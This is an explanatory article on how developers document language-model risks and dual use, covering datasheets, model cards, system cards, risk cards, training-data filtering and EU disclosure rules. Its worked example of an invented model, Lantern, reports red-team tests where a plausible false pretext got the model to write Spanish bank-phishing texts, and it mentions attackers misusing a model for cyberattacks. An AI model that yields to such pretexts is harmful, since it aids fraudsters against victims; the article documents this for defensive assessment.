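# Documenting the Risks and Dual-Use Consequences of Large Language Models

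## What the documents are and what "dual use" means

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise it. Developers and researchers document the mistakes these models might make and the ways people might misuse them. Some of these documents describe a training dataset, some describe a finished model, and others follow a single risk across many models. Most appear on the day the model or dataset is released. Language technology researchers borrowed the term "dual use" from export control to describe the harmful side of useful work, but they disagree about what it covers.

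Suppose an insurer wants a language model to answer customers' questions about their claims in English and Spanish. Before signing with a supplier, it needs to know whose Spanish the model learned from, how often the model gets policy terms wrong, whether the errors affect some customers more than others, and which filters and usage rules come with the product. Someone also has to work out how likely the chatbot is to wrongly tell a claimant that a deadline has passed, how much damage that would do, and who would deal with it. The supplier cannot do this because it does not know how the insurer handles claims.

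The insurer would find much more detail in some documents than in others. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the US government's telecommunications agency, compared the documentation for several models of the time. Meta's document for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one collection of web pages. For the successor, Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset for GPT-4, while the BigScience project published a detailed account of the data behind its model BLOOMZ. NTIA complained that when such documents omit information, such as the sources of the training data, readers cannot easily tell whether the company is withholding it or doesn't know it.

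### Hazard, harm and risk

People use these words interchangeably in conversation, and a risk document that does so becomes very hard to act on. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the same body's dictionary, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. (The entry adds that French has one word, *risque*, for both, so the muddle is not peculiar to AI.)

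*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk et al., 2023) uses a swimming pool to explain the difference between a hazard, a harm and a risk. The pool is a hazard, and a non-swimmer drowning in it is a harm. The risk is how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. A language model's tendency to produce false statements is also a hazard. It may pose a high risk when someone asks for political information and perhaps a low one when someone wants help with a short story. The model is the same in both cases, so examining it alone is not enough to determine the risk.

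Assessors can put rough numbers on a risk. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) considers the hazard of a language model whose completions encode bias in ways that disproportionately harm or benefit different groups. The paper rates the severity "critical", a grade that includes discriminatory harm leading to physical or mental injury to several people. It rates the likelihood "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten. That range spans a factor of a hundred, but it is still specific enough for a colleague to dispute, unlike the statement "the model may be biased".

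Khlaaf also explains why general-purpose models are hard to assess this way. Engineers of self-driving cars define an *operational design domain*, the specific conditions under which the car should behave properly, and assess hazards against it. A general-purpose language model has no such boundary, and Khlaaf argues that it has so many possible applications that evaluating its risks is intractable. The insurer is better placed than its supplier to assess hazards because it can set the boundary itself (claims questions, two languages, existing customers) and rate the hazards inside it.

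Khlaaf also warns that a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still hurt people. This matters when reading any statement of intended use, because evidence that a model behaves as its developer intended does not show that it is safe.

### The documents

The two oldest formats date from 2018, and both concern data. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed that anyone who publishes a language dataset should say whose speech or writing it contains and who labelled it. They wanted a long version alongside the dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every paper that uses it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their datasheet is a set of questions about a dataset of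 any kind. The answers are the creators' own account, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

Model cards followed. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. Its intended readers include software developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by the model's output who may want a remedy.

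A model card describes one model and leaves out the system around it. Meta made this argument when it introduced system cards in February 2022, in a passage that NTIA quotes. Meta's example was an image classifier that may flag harmful content in one product and help recommend posts in another. Language models now usually reach customers with filters, usage rules and monitoring, and a system card covers these along with the model. Some developers publish a document of this kind but call it a model card.

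Derczynski and colleagues introduced risk cards in 2023 because they found general lists of harms too broad to apply to a particular product and model cards too narrow. Many models share the same risk, so with model cards each developer would have to write it up again. A risk card describes one risk in a form that anyone can reuse. A risk register is a general management tool, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define as a repository of all risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans.

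| Document | What it describes | Who writes it | Who reads it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | One dataset: its purpose, contents, collection and suitable uses | The dataset's creators | People deciding whether to train or test a model on it | During the dataset's creation, stage by stage |
| Model card | One trained model: intended uses, test results, limits | The model's developer | Buyers, software developers, policymakers, affected people | At release |
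| System card | A deployed model together with its safeguards | The developer of the product | Users, outside experts, regulators | At launch |
| Risk card | One risk, whichever model it appears in | Anyone with evidence of the risk | Auditors, testers, developers, policymakers | At any time, with later edits |
| Risk register | Every risk that an organisation is tracking, with owners and plans | The organisation that runs the product | Its managers and auditors | Before launch, then at each review |

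The insurer would read the first four and write the fifth. Derczynski and colleagues include this situation among the uses of risk cards, where auditors check a model before their organisation acquires it.

### Competing meanings of "dual use"

In export control, dual-use items are those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the European Union's summary of its Regulation 2021/821. The regulation entered into force on 9 September 2021. Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* reports that the regulation also covers anything that could help someone design, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An item qualifies because of what a person could do with it, even if nobody has misused it yet.

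Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, brought the term to language research but used it differently, to mean unintended consequences of research that negatively affect people's lives. They point out that methods for analysing writing style can identify the author of a historic text but also unmask a political dissenter. Similarly, software that decodes slang can help censors, and techniques that detect fake reviews can also generate them. They add that tools for search and education can reinforce prescriptive norms, without any ill will, when they work badly on non-standard language.

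In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) found neither definition adequate. They argue that the civil and military definition fits only some language projects, and that Hovy and Spruit's does not cover malicious reuse. They define dual use as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that their makers developed without harmful intent, a definition they refined with the help of a survey of researchers. It excludes harm that nobody intended and work whose primary purpose is already harmful. Their example of such work is predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

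Their objection to Hovy and Spruit seems overstated. The censor and the writer of fake reviews are malicious reusers by any standard, and the consequences are "unintended" only in the sense that the researcher did not intend them. The older definition is better understood as a broad one that already includes most of the newer one. Van Miltenburg (2025) reads it that way in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, describing Kaffee and colleagues' version as narrower and choosing the broad one.

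The broad definition covers too much. When van Miltenburg asked specialists in text generation about dual-use issues, the 23 who replied named disinformation and scams, but also lost livelihoods in creative work, the energy consumption of models and a loss of language diversity. One called the question ridiculous because a hammer or a kitchen sink would also qualify. Van Miltenburg himself excluded the poor treatment of workers who rate model outputs, reasoning that the field can control it and that calling it dual use would excuse researchers too easily.

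### How the definition decides what gets recorded

Suppose a university group releases a translation system and logs what happens. Over the next year, the system repeatedly turns gender-neutral sentences about doctors into sentences about men. A gang uses it to write scam messages in a language none of its members speak. An army unit uses it to read foreign radio traffic.

Under Hovy and Spruit's definition, both the biased translations and the scam belong in the log. The translations qualify because they caused unintended harm. Kaffee and colleagues would include only the scam, because their definition explicitly excludes gendered disparities in machine translation. Neither entry would matter to an export-control officer. The army's use would matter because it shows that the software has a military application, but the officer would have asked about that before the software left the country.

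The group also needs different evidence for each definition. A technical description of the system may be enough for export control. The group needs to know how the system affects people to apply the broad definition, and what a user intended to apply the narrow one, which outsiders can seldom find out.

Even Kaffee and colleagues have difficulty with intent. As an example of misuse, they cite an online mental health company that used ChatGPT to answer people seeking help. This raised concerns about consent, but the company presumably did not intend to hurt anyone. State surveillance is hard to classify for a different reason. Respondents to their survey named it as a danger of translation research, but the definition of harm excludes "sanction", roughly violence that those in power regard as justified. A police force reading translated messages under a warrant may or may not count as harm.

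From here on, "dual use" on its own has Kaffee and colleagues' meaning, because a log of everything unintended would soon fill up with matters that belong elsewhere. The biased translations, for example, belong in the model card, where Mitchell and colleagues ask for test results broken down by group.

### Why a release document can say little about misuse

A developer writing a model card can list the misuses that come to mind, but testing them all is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way someone might use a system. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify its trained parameters, users can also remove the safeguards the developer described.

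Some of the information the developer would need does not exist yet. The report defines *marginal risk* as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a rival later publishes a stronger model, the marginal risk of leaving the older one online may fall, even though the older model has not changed.

Mitchell and colleagues recall that systematic biases in commercial face detection, criminal justice software and other systems came to light only after the systems were in use and the people affected spoke up. Deliberate misuse is probably harder to discover than these errors, because someone using a model for fraud has every reason to keep quiet.

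The cyberattacks of 2025 show that a hazard can be identified before its risk can be estimated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a detailed report by the developer Anthropic that attackers had misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks that year. Derczynski and colleagues had reprinted a list of harms in 2023 that already included help with writing code for cyberattacks, and any developer could have copied that hazard into a model card. But nobody could have said in advance who would carry out the attacks, how much of the work the model would do or how much damage would follow. Without those details, a hazard is not yet a risk in the sense that Khlaaf and the standards bodies use. Tests before release help somewhat because they show whether a model *could* help an attacker, but they can't show how many people will use it for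 attacks.

Much of the missing information becomes available after publication. Kaffee and colleagues observe that potential harms are often easier to identify once researchers have produced something. However, the researchers they surveyed thought about misuse mostly while choosing a topic and writing the paper, and less after publishing it.

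## Documenting the training data with a datasheet

A datasheet covers seven stages of a dataset's life, from the reason for creating it to the plan for maintaining it. Gebru and colleagues want the creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer each stage's questions when they reach that stage, while they can still change what they are doing. Many of the questions are about plain facts such as the dataset's size, funding or licence, but every stage has at least one that helps a reader worried about deliberate misuse.

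### The seven stages

Under *motivation*, the creators explain who made the dataset, for whom, and who funded it. Funding from an interior ministry, for example, could suggest that a collection of political forum posts is meant for surveillance. Under *composition*, they state whether anyone could identify individuals in the dataset, directly or by combining it with other data. Names, employers and home towns are useful to scammers as well as researchers, and a model trained on them may repeat them. Under *collection*, they state whether people consented to the use of their data and whether they can later withdraw that consent. Someone who once posted in a support group for abuse victims may urgently need to do so.

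Under *preprocessing*, Gebru and colleagues ask whether the creators kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version and, if so, for a link to it, so that others can use it in ways nobody has thought of yet. That link can expose harmful material that the cleaning removed, such as instructions for making nerve agents. It is safer to say that a raw copy exists, who holds it and how a researcher can apply to see it.

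Under *uses*, the creators list tasks the dataset should not be used for. A good answer also explains why. For example, the forum posts are unsuitable for training authorship-detection software because their writers used pseudonyms to avoid arrest. The *distribution* section includes a question about export controls, where "dual use" means having both civil and military uses.

The *maintenance* questions include whether older versions will stay available. Removing some hazardous documents from version 2 achieves very little if version 1 is still on the same page. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that this part of the datasheet does not specifically address security. Creators could fill the gap by recording who can alter the files and publishing a checksum, a short code computed from a file that lets users detect a changed copy.

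For text, Bender and Friedman's data statements also describe the people who produced and labelled it. The labellers' native language and socioeconomic status may be worth recording. This matters for misuse because developers often train filters on labelled examples. If the labellers know only standard English, a filter for threats may let through threats in slang and remove harmless jokes in dialect. A test set labelled by the same people would not reveal these errors.

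### When nobody can read the dataset

These questions suit a dataset that its creators can look through. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a web collection that held 97 billion documents after the developers removed exact duplicates. At one second per document, one reader would need about 3,000 years. The writer of the datasheet therefore has to rely on samples, automated summaries or records of where the text came from.

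Sampling works well for common problems. *CuraWeb* (2026) tested its filtering rules on sampled documents and dropped five rules that were imprecise or likely to remove too much specialist text. Rare material is much harder to find this way. A reviewer who reads 10,000 random documents and finds no weapons instructions can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a collection of 97 billion documents would contain about 29 million with weapons instructions.

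Automated summaries cover the whole dataset, but they only count what a program can recognise. *FLUX* (2026) lists how much each filter removed from 10,000 files of web pages. The language filter removed 156 million documents and 81% of all tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), while a blocklist of websites removed 12,057 documents. These counts don't show whether those 12,057 documents should have been removed or how many similar pages stayed in. The table also gives the blocklist's share as 0.26% of the text, but dividing its own token counts gives about 0.004%.

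Source-level records list the websites and ready-made datasets used, with the amount of text from each. They help a publisher who wants to know whether a model learned from its articles. They are less useful for identifying hazards, because a single chemistry forum can contain both homework questions and recipes for explosives.

A sensible datasheet for a large corpus probably uses all of these. It lists the sources for the whole corpus and the counts for each filter. Human reviewers read only the documents that a filter flagged or nearly flagged, because hazardous text is much more common there than in a random sample.

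### Data facts that bear on dual use

The most important of these facts, especially for an open-weight model, is whether the developer removed hazardous technical text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out material related to biological threats and trained models from scratch on the remaining text. They first flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". In the main training phase, they removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the total. For the final phase, they tried adding a classifier, a small model used to check whether a flagged document is about the unwanted topic. This reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

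The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted topics, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. They still resisted relearning the material after further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The other safeguards the researchers tested failed much earlier under this kind of attack. However, the filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when given a passage containing it. A datasheet can therefore record the filter as a safeguard, but readers can't conclude from it that a product with a search tool is safe.

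O'Brien and colleagues also looked at developers who had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their data. None gave precise details of what and how much they had removed, how they had removed it, or how they had judged the result.

The last item needs two numbers, the filter's *miss rate* (the share of hazardous documents it leaves in) and its *precision* (the share of removed documents that were hazardous). In *DETER* (2026), which used medical text as the target, one setting removed 99% of the medical documents, but more than half of what it removed was not medical. At the setting with the best F1 score, a standard measure combining the two kinds of error, the filter would have left in 15% of the medical documents. *DETER* adds that a model's grasp of the target subject improves quickly when even a few such documents get past a filter.

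Precision alone can make a detection method look much better than it is. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) examined test questions that leak into training data. Searching for exact copies never flagged a document wrongly, but it found only 7–9% of the confirmed leaks.

The datasheet should also record which version of the data each model was trained on. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could give the public a model trained on filtered text and give trusted users a fully capable one. The developer would need fairly little compute to train the filtered-out dual-use text back in. Two models with almost the same name could then differ in their dual-use knowledge.

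Personal data can help someone impersonate or stalk the people it describes. Synthetic data is text that another model generated. If that model learned from unfiltered text, its output may reintroduce, in new words, hazardous knowledge that a filter removed, so the creators should name the model and run the filter on its output too.

### A worked example

Here is how the relevant part of a datasheet might look for Harbour, an invented corpus of web text.

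| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size and sources | 4 billion documents, about 2 trillion words. A separate file lists every website with its word count. |
| Hazardous technical text | A filter for detailed chemical and biological weapons content removed 950,000 whole documents. Reviewers judged 40% of a random sample of these hazardous. |
| Miss rate | 5%. The filter missed 20 of 400 hazardous documents in a test set, all of them in English. |
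| Hazardous text remaining | About 20,000 documents, or 10 million words. |
| Raw copy | Kept offline. Researchers can apply to the data security officer for access. |
| Personal data | Software masked email addresses and phone numbers. Reviewers still found a private person's contact details in 7 of 1,000 random documents, which suggests about 28 million in the whole corpus. |
| Synthetic data | 120 billion words (6%) from one named model that learned from unfiltered text. The weapons filter also screened this output. |
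| Unsuitable uses | Identifying anonymous writers, because the corpus includes posts from support forums. |

The creators can calculate how many hazardous documents remain in the corpus, even though they can't count them directly. If 40% of the 950,000 removed documents were hazardous, the filter caught 380,000 hazardous documents. With a miss rate of 5%, those are 95% of the original total, which was 380,000 ÷ 0.95 = 400,000. The other 20,000 are still in the corpus. At an average of 500 words each, they contain 10 million words, about as much as a hundred books.

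The creators could also correctly describe Harbour as 99.9995% free of hazardous text, but the figure would be of little use because a hundred books on chemical and biological weapons may be enough for a model to learn from.

The figure of 20,000 is uncertain. A test set of 400 documents is consistent with a true miss rate of about 3.3% to 7.6%, which would leave roughly 13,000 to 31,000 documents. The test set was also entirely in English, so the filter may be much worse at catching hazardous documents in Russian or Chinese. The two settings from *DETER* would leave 4,000 or 60,000 of the same 400,000 documents, so a datasheet that only mentions "filtering for hazardous content" could describe either result, despite the fifteenfold difference. A hospital that wants a model to answer questions about poisoning would also want to know that Harbour's filter removed 570,000 harmless documents.

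### What people leave blank

Few real datasheets are this complete. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, provides a template for a dataset card, which is similar to a datasheet but shorter. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 72% of 6,758 datasets had no card. In a sample of 321 cards, creators had at least partly filled in 68% of the dataset description, 67% of the structure, 17% of the section on how they made the dataset, and only 9% of the section on considerations for using it.

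Popular datasets have more complete documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards and found that 86% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% for datasets with no downloads. The study detected sections by their titles, so a card with all five may still contain little information.

The layout of Hugging Face's template may partly explain the neglect, because it gathers considerations for use into one section. Gebru and colleagues originally put legal and ethical questions in a separate section, but spread them across the rest of the datasheet after finding that product teams tended to avoid that section. Working out who might misuse a dataset also takes more thought than reporting how many rows it has.

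Gebru and colleagues worded their questions to discourage one-word answers, but people can still give them. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of methods for instructing language models, includes a datasheet that answers "No" to the question of whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. That may well be right for a collection of research papers, but a reader can't tell whether anyone considered the question.

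Copying is another problem. *Data Cards* (2022), which proposes a similar format, reports that people often started from a finished card for a similar dataset instead of the blank template, and deleted sections they considered irrelevant. A reader can check for copied text by searching for a distinctive sentence from the card.

Using a language model to write the card does not solve the problem either. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models draft cards from papers and code repositories. The drafts agreed closely on ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained little about them. The researchers also tested other models and found that more complete cards tended to be less faithful to the source.

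### The European Union's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form the summary must take. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before the requirement began have until August 2027 to comply.

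Developers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped, with a lower requirement for small companies. They must also state whether they trained on user data and which models generated any synthetic data. They report the total amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle box covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Harbour and a corpus a thousandth of its size would both fall in that range.

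The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, so developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of sources. If they licensed data from rights holders, they only have to say so and state its type, such as text or images.

The biggest gap for dual use is in the section on removing illegal content. Developers describe in general terms their measures against material that is illegal under EU law, particularly child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, and need not report an error rate. Most virology papers are legal, so a developer who keeps or removes thousands of them has no required field in which to mention it. Harbour's 20,000 remaining documents would probably not appear in the summary.

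California's law, in force since January 2026, includes cleaning and filtering among its twelve categories. But in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) finds the early disclosures broad and vague, and argues that a list of contents reveals little about why a developer chose them. Similarly, a filter's 15% miss rate could result from a deliberate decision to preserve medical text or from nobody checking the filter.

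Compliance with the EU rule started slowly. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) built a scoring system with 242 checks, but in January 2026 they found only five documents to test it on. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In the document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about training on public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

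By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 summaries and 46 more models that appeared to need one but had none. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each got a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias got an A+ for one of its summaries. These grades measure how well a developer completed the template, so even an A+ does not indicate how much hazardous text a model learned from. Bria AI, whose image model used only licensed data, got an A for usefulness in the first round partly because the template requires little information about licensed data.

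## Writing the risk sections of a model card

A developer can learn from Harbour's datasheet that about 20,000 hazardous documents remain in the corpus, but not whether a model trained on them can explain how to make a nerve agent. That information belongs in the model card, along with what the model is for and where it fails. Most developers fill in the technical sections of a card but leave the risk sections blank or copy them from another card.

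### The nine original sections

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections, which developers could adapt to their own model and readers.

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | The groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect the results |
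| Metrics | The measures of performance and any thresholds for decisions |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets and the reasons for choosing them |
| Training data | The same for the training data, or at least a summary of who and what appears in it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
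| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else that users should know |

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to expose errors that affect some people more than others. They ask for results for combinations of groups because results for one group at a time can hide a problem. They cite a failed lawsuit from 1976, in which the judges reasoned that General Motors hired both women and Black people and so could not have discriminated against Black women. But the company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for its factories. Similarly, a speech recogniser could do well on average for women and for Scots but fail Scottish women.

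The out-of-scope entry in a model card is modelled on the warning labels of food and toys. One example is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". This helps someone who might pick the wrong model by mistake, but it doesn't address fraud, for which a fluent model is well suited. None of the card's nine sections deals specifically with deliberate misuse, so developers often put it next to the out-of-scope uses. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a card that does this. Under one heading, the developer warns against using the model to assess job applicants, because it is too unreliable, and forbids using it for spam and harassment. A reader could easily conclude that the model is bad at all of these, even though it may be very good at writing spam.

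On Hugging Face, a model card is the README file in the model's folder, with some machine-readable data added, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The site's template puts most of the risk information in a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the work between three roles, all of which fall to one person if they upload a model alone. The project organiser describes the model and its uses. The developer reports the training and test results and helps with the limitations. A "sociotechnic", who understands how technology and society affect each other, writes about bias and risks.

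Because the file is free text, developers also name their sections as they like. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Usage information alone appeared under 97 names. A buyer comparing the risks of ten models may therefore have to read all ten cards in full.

### From model cards to system cards

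A system card covers a model together with its safeguards. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) argue in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* for documenting the whole system as well as its parts, because a part can behave differently when combined with others. For example, adding a search tool to the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could supply the knowledge about biological threats that the models lack.

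OpenAI had adopted the system card format by 2022. *Model Card Guidebook* (Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, 2022) lists model cards for OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, but a system card for its image generator DALL-E 2. Later system cards cover much more. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documents that five leading developers published for their 2025 models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 covered attacks by outside testers, assessments of biological and cyber risks (the subject of the next section) and the protections around the model. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 also covered the risks of letting the model act on its own.

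All this makes a system card hard to read and a lot of work to write. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted one or two pages, but Winecoff and Bogen note that technical reports such as those for Llama 2 and GPT-4 can exceed 50 pages of dense prose. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds that system cards are costly to maintain, mostly qualitative and less suitable for small or specialised models. Mamirov and colleagues complain that many are too general to act on. A hospital can read about dozens of tests in a system card and still not know whether it needs an extra filter.

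A system card for an open-weight model can also mislead readers, because the results may depend on safeguards that users can remove. A developer who offers both a chat app and the weights should mark every result that depends on the app.

### Turning a warning into a usable entry

Many risk sections contain warnings such as "may generate harmful content". Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such warnings leave out how the developer tested the model, which failures occurred and under what conditions the safeguards stopped working. This warning also applies to almost every chat model, so it doesn't help readers choose between them.

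Suppose a developer trains a chat model called Lantern on Harbour, runs it in an app and publishes the weights. A usable entry for fraud, one of the harms behind the vague warning, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Writing text messages in Spanish that pretend to come from a bank and ask the recipient to log in. |
| Actor | A fraudster who speaks no Spanish and cannot program. |
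| Conditions | Lantern 1.2 in the developer's app, with the standard filters. The user gives a false but plausible work-related reason. |
| Evidence | In March 2026, testers made 200 such requests. Lantern wrote 116 of the messages, and native speakers judged 87 of them convincing. When testers admitted the real purpose, Lantern wrote 10 out of 200. |
| Comparison | An older open-weight model without filters produced 60 convincing messages from the same 200 requests. |
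| Countermeasure | Since April, the app has blocked messages that combine a bank's name with a link. In a test with 200 new requests, 18 convincing messages got through. The filter does not come with the weights. |
| Not tested | Other languages, phone scripts, and copies of Lantern that someone has modified. |

The *actor* matters because a fraudster who writes good Spanish would gain much less from Lantern. The *conditions* matter even more because Lantern refuses 95% of attempts at fraud when the requests are honest, but only 42% when the user tells a simple lie. If the developer had tested only honest requests, it could have reported the 95% figure as Lantern's refusal rate for fraud.

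The *comparison* gives a rough idea of the marginal risk. Since April, the app has produced fewer convincing messages than the older model, so it probably adds little to what a fraudster could already get. But someone who downloads the published weights avoids the new filter and can probably do at least as well as the testers did in March, when they obtained 87 convincing messages. The weights are therefore the greater concern, and the developer has not tested modified copies of them.

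The insurer from the first section would notice that the filter looks for the names of banks, so it would not stop messages that pretend to come from an insurance company. The insurer could then ask for a broader filter or build its own. It would not have thought to do either after reading "may generate harmful content".

The same fields work for unintentional harm. If a chatbot gives claimants the wrong deadline, the actor is an ordinary customer, and the conditions might be a question about two policies at once. In both cases the entry leaves out how often the situation will arise, because tests before release can't measure that.

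The developer also has to decide how much to reveal. Quoting the most successful lie would help fraudsters, so the entry describes only the kind of lie, and the developer could share the exact wording with researchers on request. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues acknowledge in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* that malicious users could exploit any list of a model's failures, including their own, but point out that their catalog contains only risks that developers had already published.

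### What developers write about risk

To build the catalog, Rao and colleagues downloaded every model card on Hugging Face in July 2024. Of 765,973 models, 461,181 had a card. The researchers searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics, then removed those with identical text.

| | Cards | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All model cards | 461,181 | 100% |
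| With a section on risk | 64,116 | 14% |
| With information in that section | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| With a risk section unlike any other | 2,672 | 0.6% |

The researchers describe 96% of the risk sections as exact duplicates. Most of these, in 52,983 cards, contain only the default template, with its request for information about risks left unanswered. Of the 9,668 cards with real content, roughly 7,000 seem to repeat another card's text.

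Some copying is reasonable, because many developers *fine-tune* an existing model, meaning they train it a little further for a new purpose, and the new model may inherit the original's weaknesses. But it can also acquire new ones, which a copied risk section would omit. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content.

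Rao and colleagues then used GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase. On a sample of 50 cards, it agreed with human readers 90% of the time. After removing repeats and merging similar phrases by hand, they had 2,863 distinct risks. Some were specific enough to act on, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens or a bias towards female anime characters. Others, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", were too vague to be useful. For one video model, the developer had written only that it "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to fraud, political disinformation or a feature meant to attract users.

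Documentation did not improve as the number of models grew. The share of cards with a risk section fell from 17% in an October 2022 snapshot to 14% in 2024. Among the sections with unique text, the average length fell from 883 to 760 characters.

The researchers also compared the risks that developers listed with those in two other collections. The MIT Risk Repository contains 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. The AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of harm, contained 869 incidents in January 2025. For this comparison, the researchers counted all 37,401 risk mentions in the cards, including repeats.

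| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which made up 27% and 24% of the incidents, respectively. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers have a blind spot for misuse.

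They are probably right, but the gap between 4% and 22% is weak evidence for it, because risk mentions count kinds of harm and incidents count events. If a developer writes one sentence about scams and nine about different technical faults, scams make up 10% of the mentions, even if every later incident is a scam. The models also differ, since language models made up 62% of those on Hugging Face, while the incidents include fake videos of politicians and a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray.

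The incident figures also depend on what journalists report. Rao and colleagues warn that media coverage may bias the database and that slow, widespread harms seldom make the news. A fake video of a member of Congress is more likely to be reported than a chatbot that gives thousands of tenants slightly wrong advice, which could inflate the share of misuse. But fraud victims are often too embarrassed to come forward and may not know that the scammer used AI, which would make the share too low. The true figure could be well above or below 22%.

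The researchers also tested GPT-4o against the MIT repository's own labels. It agreed on 83% of the risks, and most of the disagreements involved malicious use, misinformation or technical failures. The researchers fairly argue that many of these risks fit more than one category, but this also means the boundary around "malicious use" is blurred.

The vague entries are better evidence of a blind spot than the percentages are. A developer who writes "outputs realistic faces" has almost described impersonation but has not mentioned a victim, a fraudster or a countermeasure.

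### The 500 most-downloaded models

Popular models have fuller cards. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had fields about safety, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

The last figure depends on how the researchers counted. Alibaba has a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but Chae and colleagues left it out because the model cards and licences do not mention it. Including it would have almost doubled the figure to about 40%. Their choice makes sense from the reader's side, since someone who reads only the card and the licence would not learn of the policy.

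A policy can also contradict the licence. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which cover 61.4% of the models, let people use a model for almost anything. If a developer forbids surveillance in the model card but releases the model under Apache 2.0, Chae and colleagues expect the licence to prevail often. A careful developer would check the licence before writing "prohibited" in a risk section.

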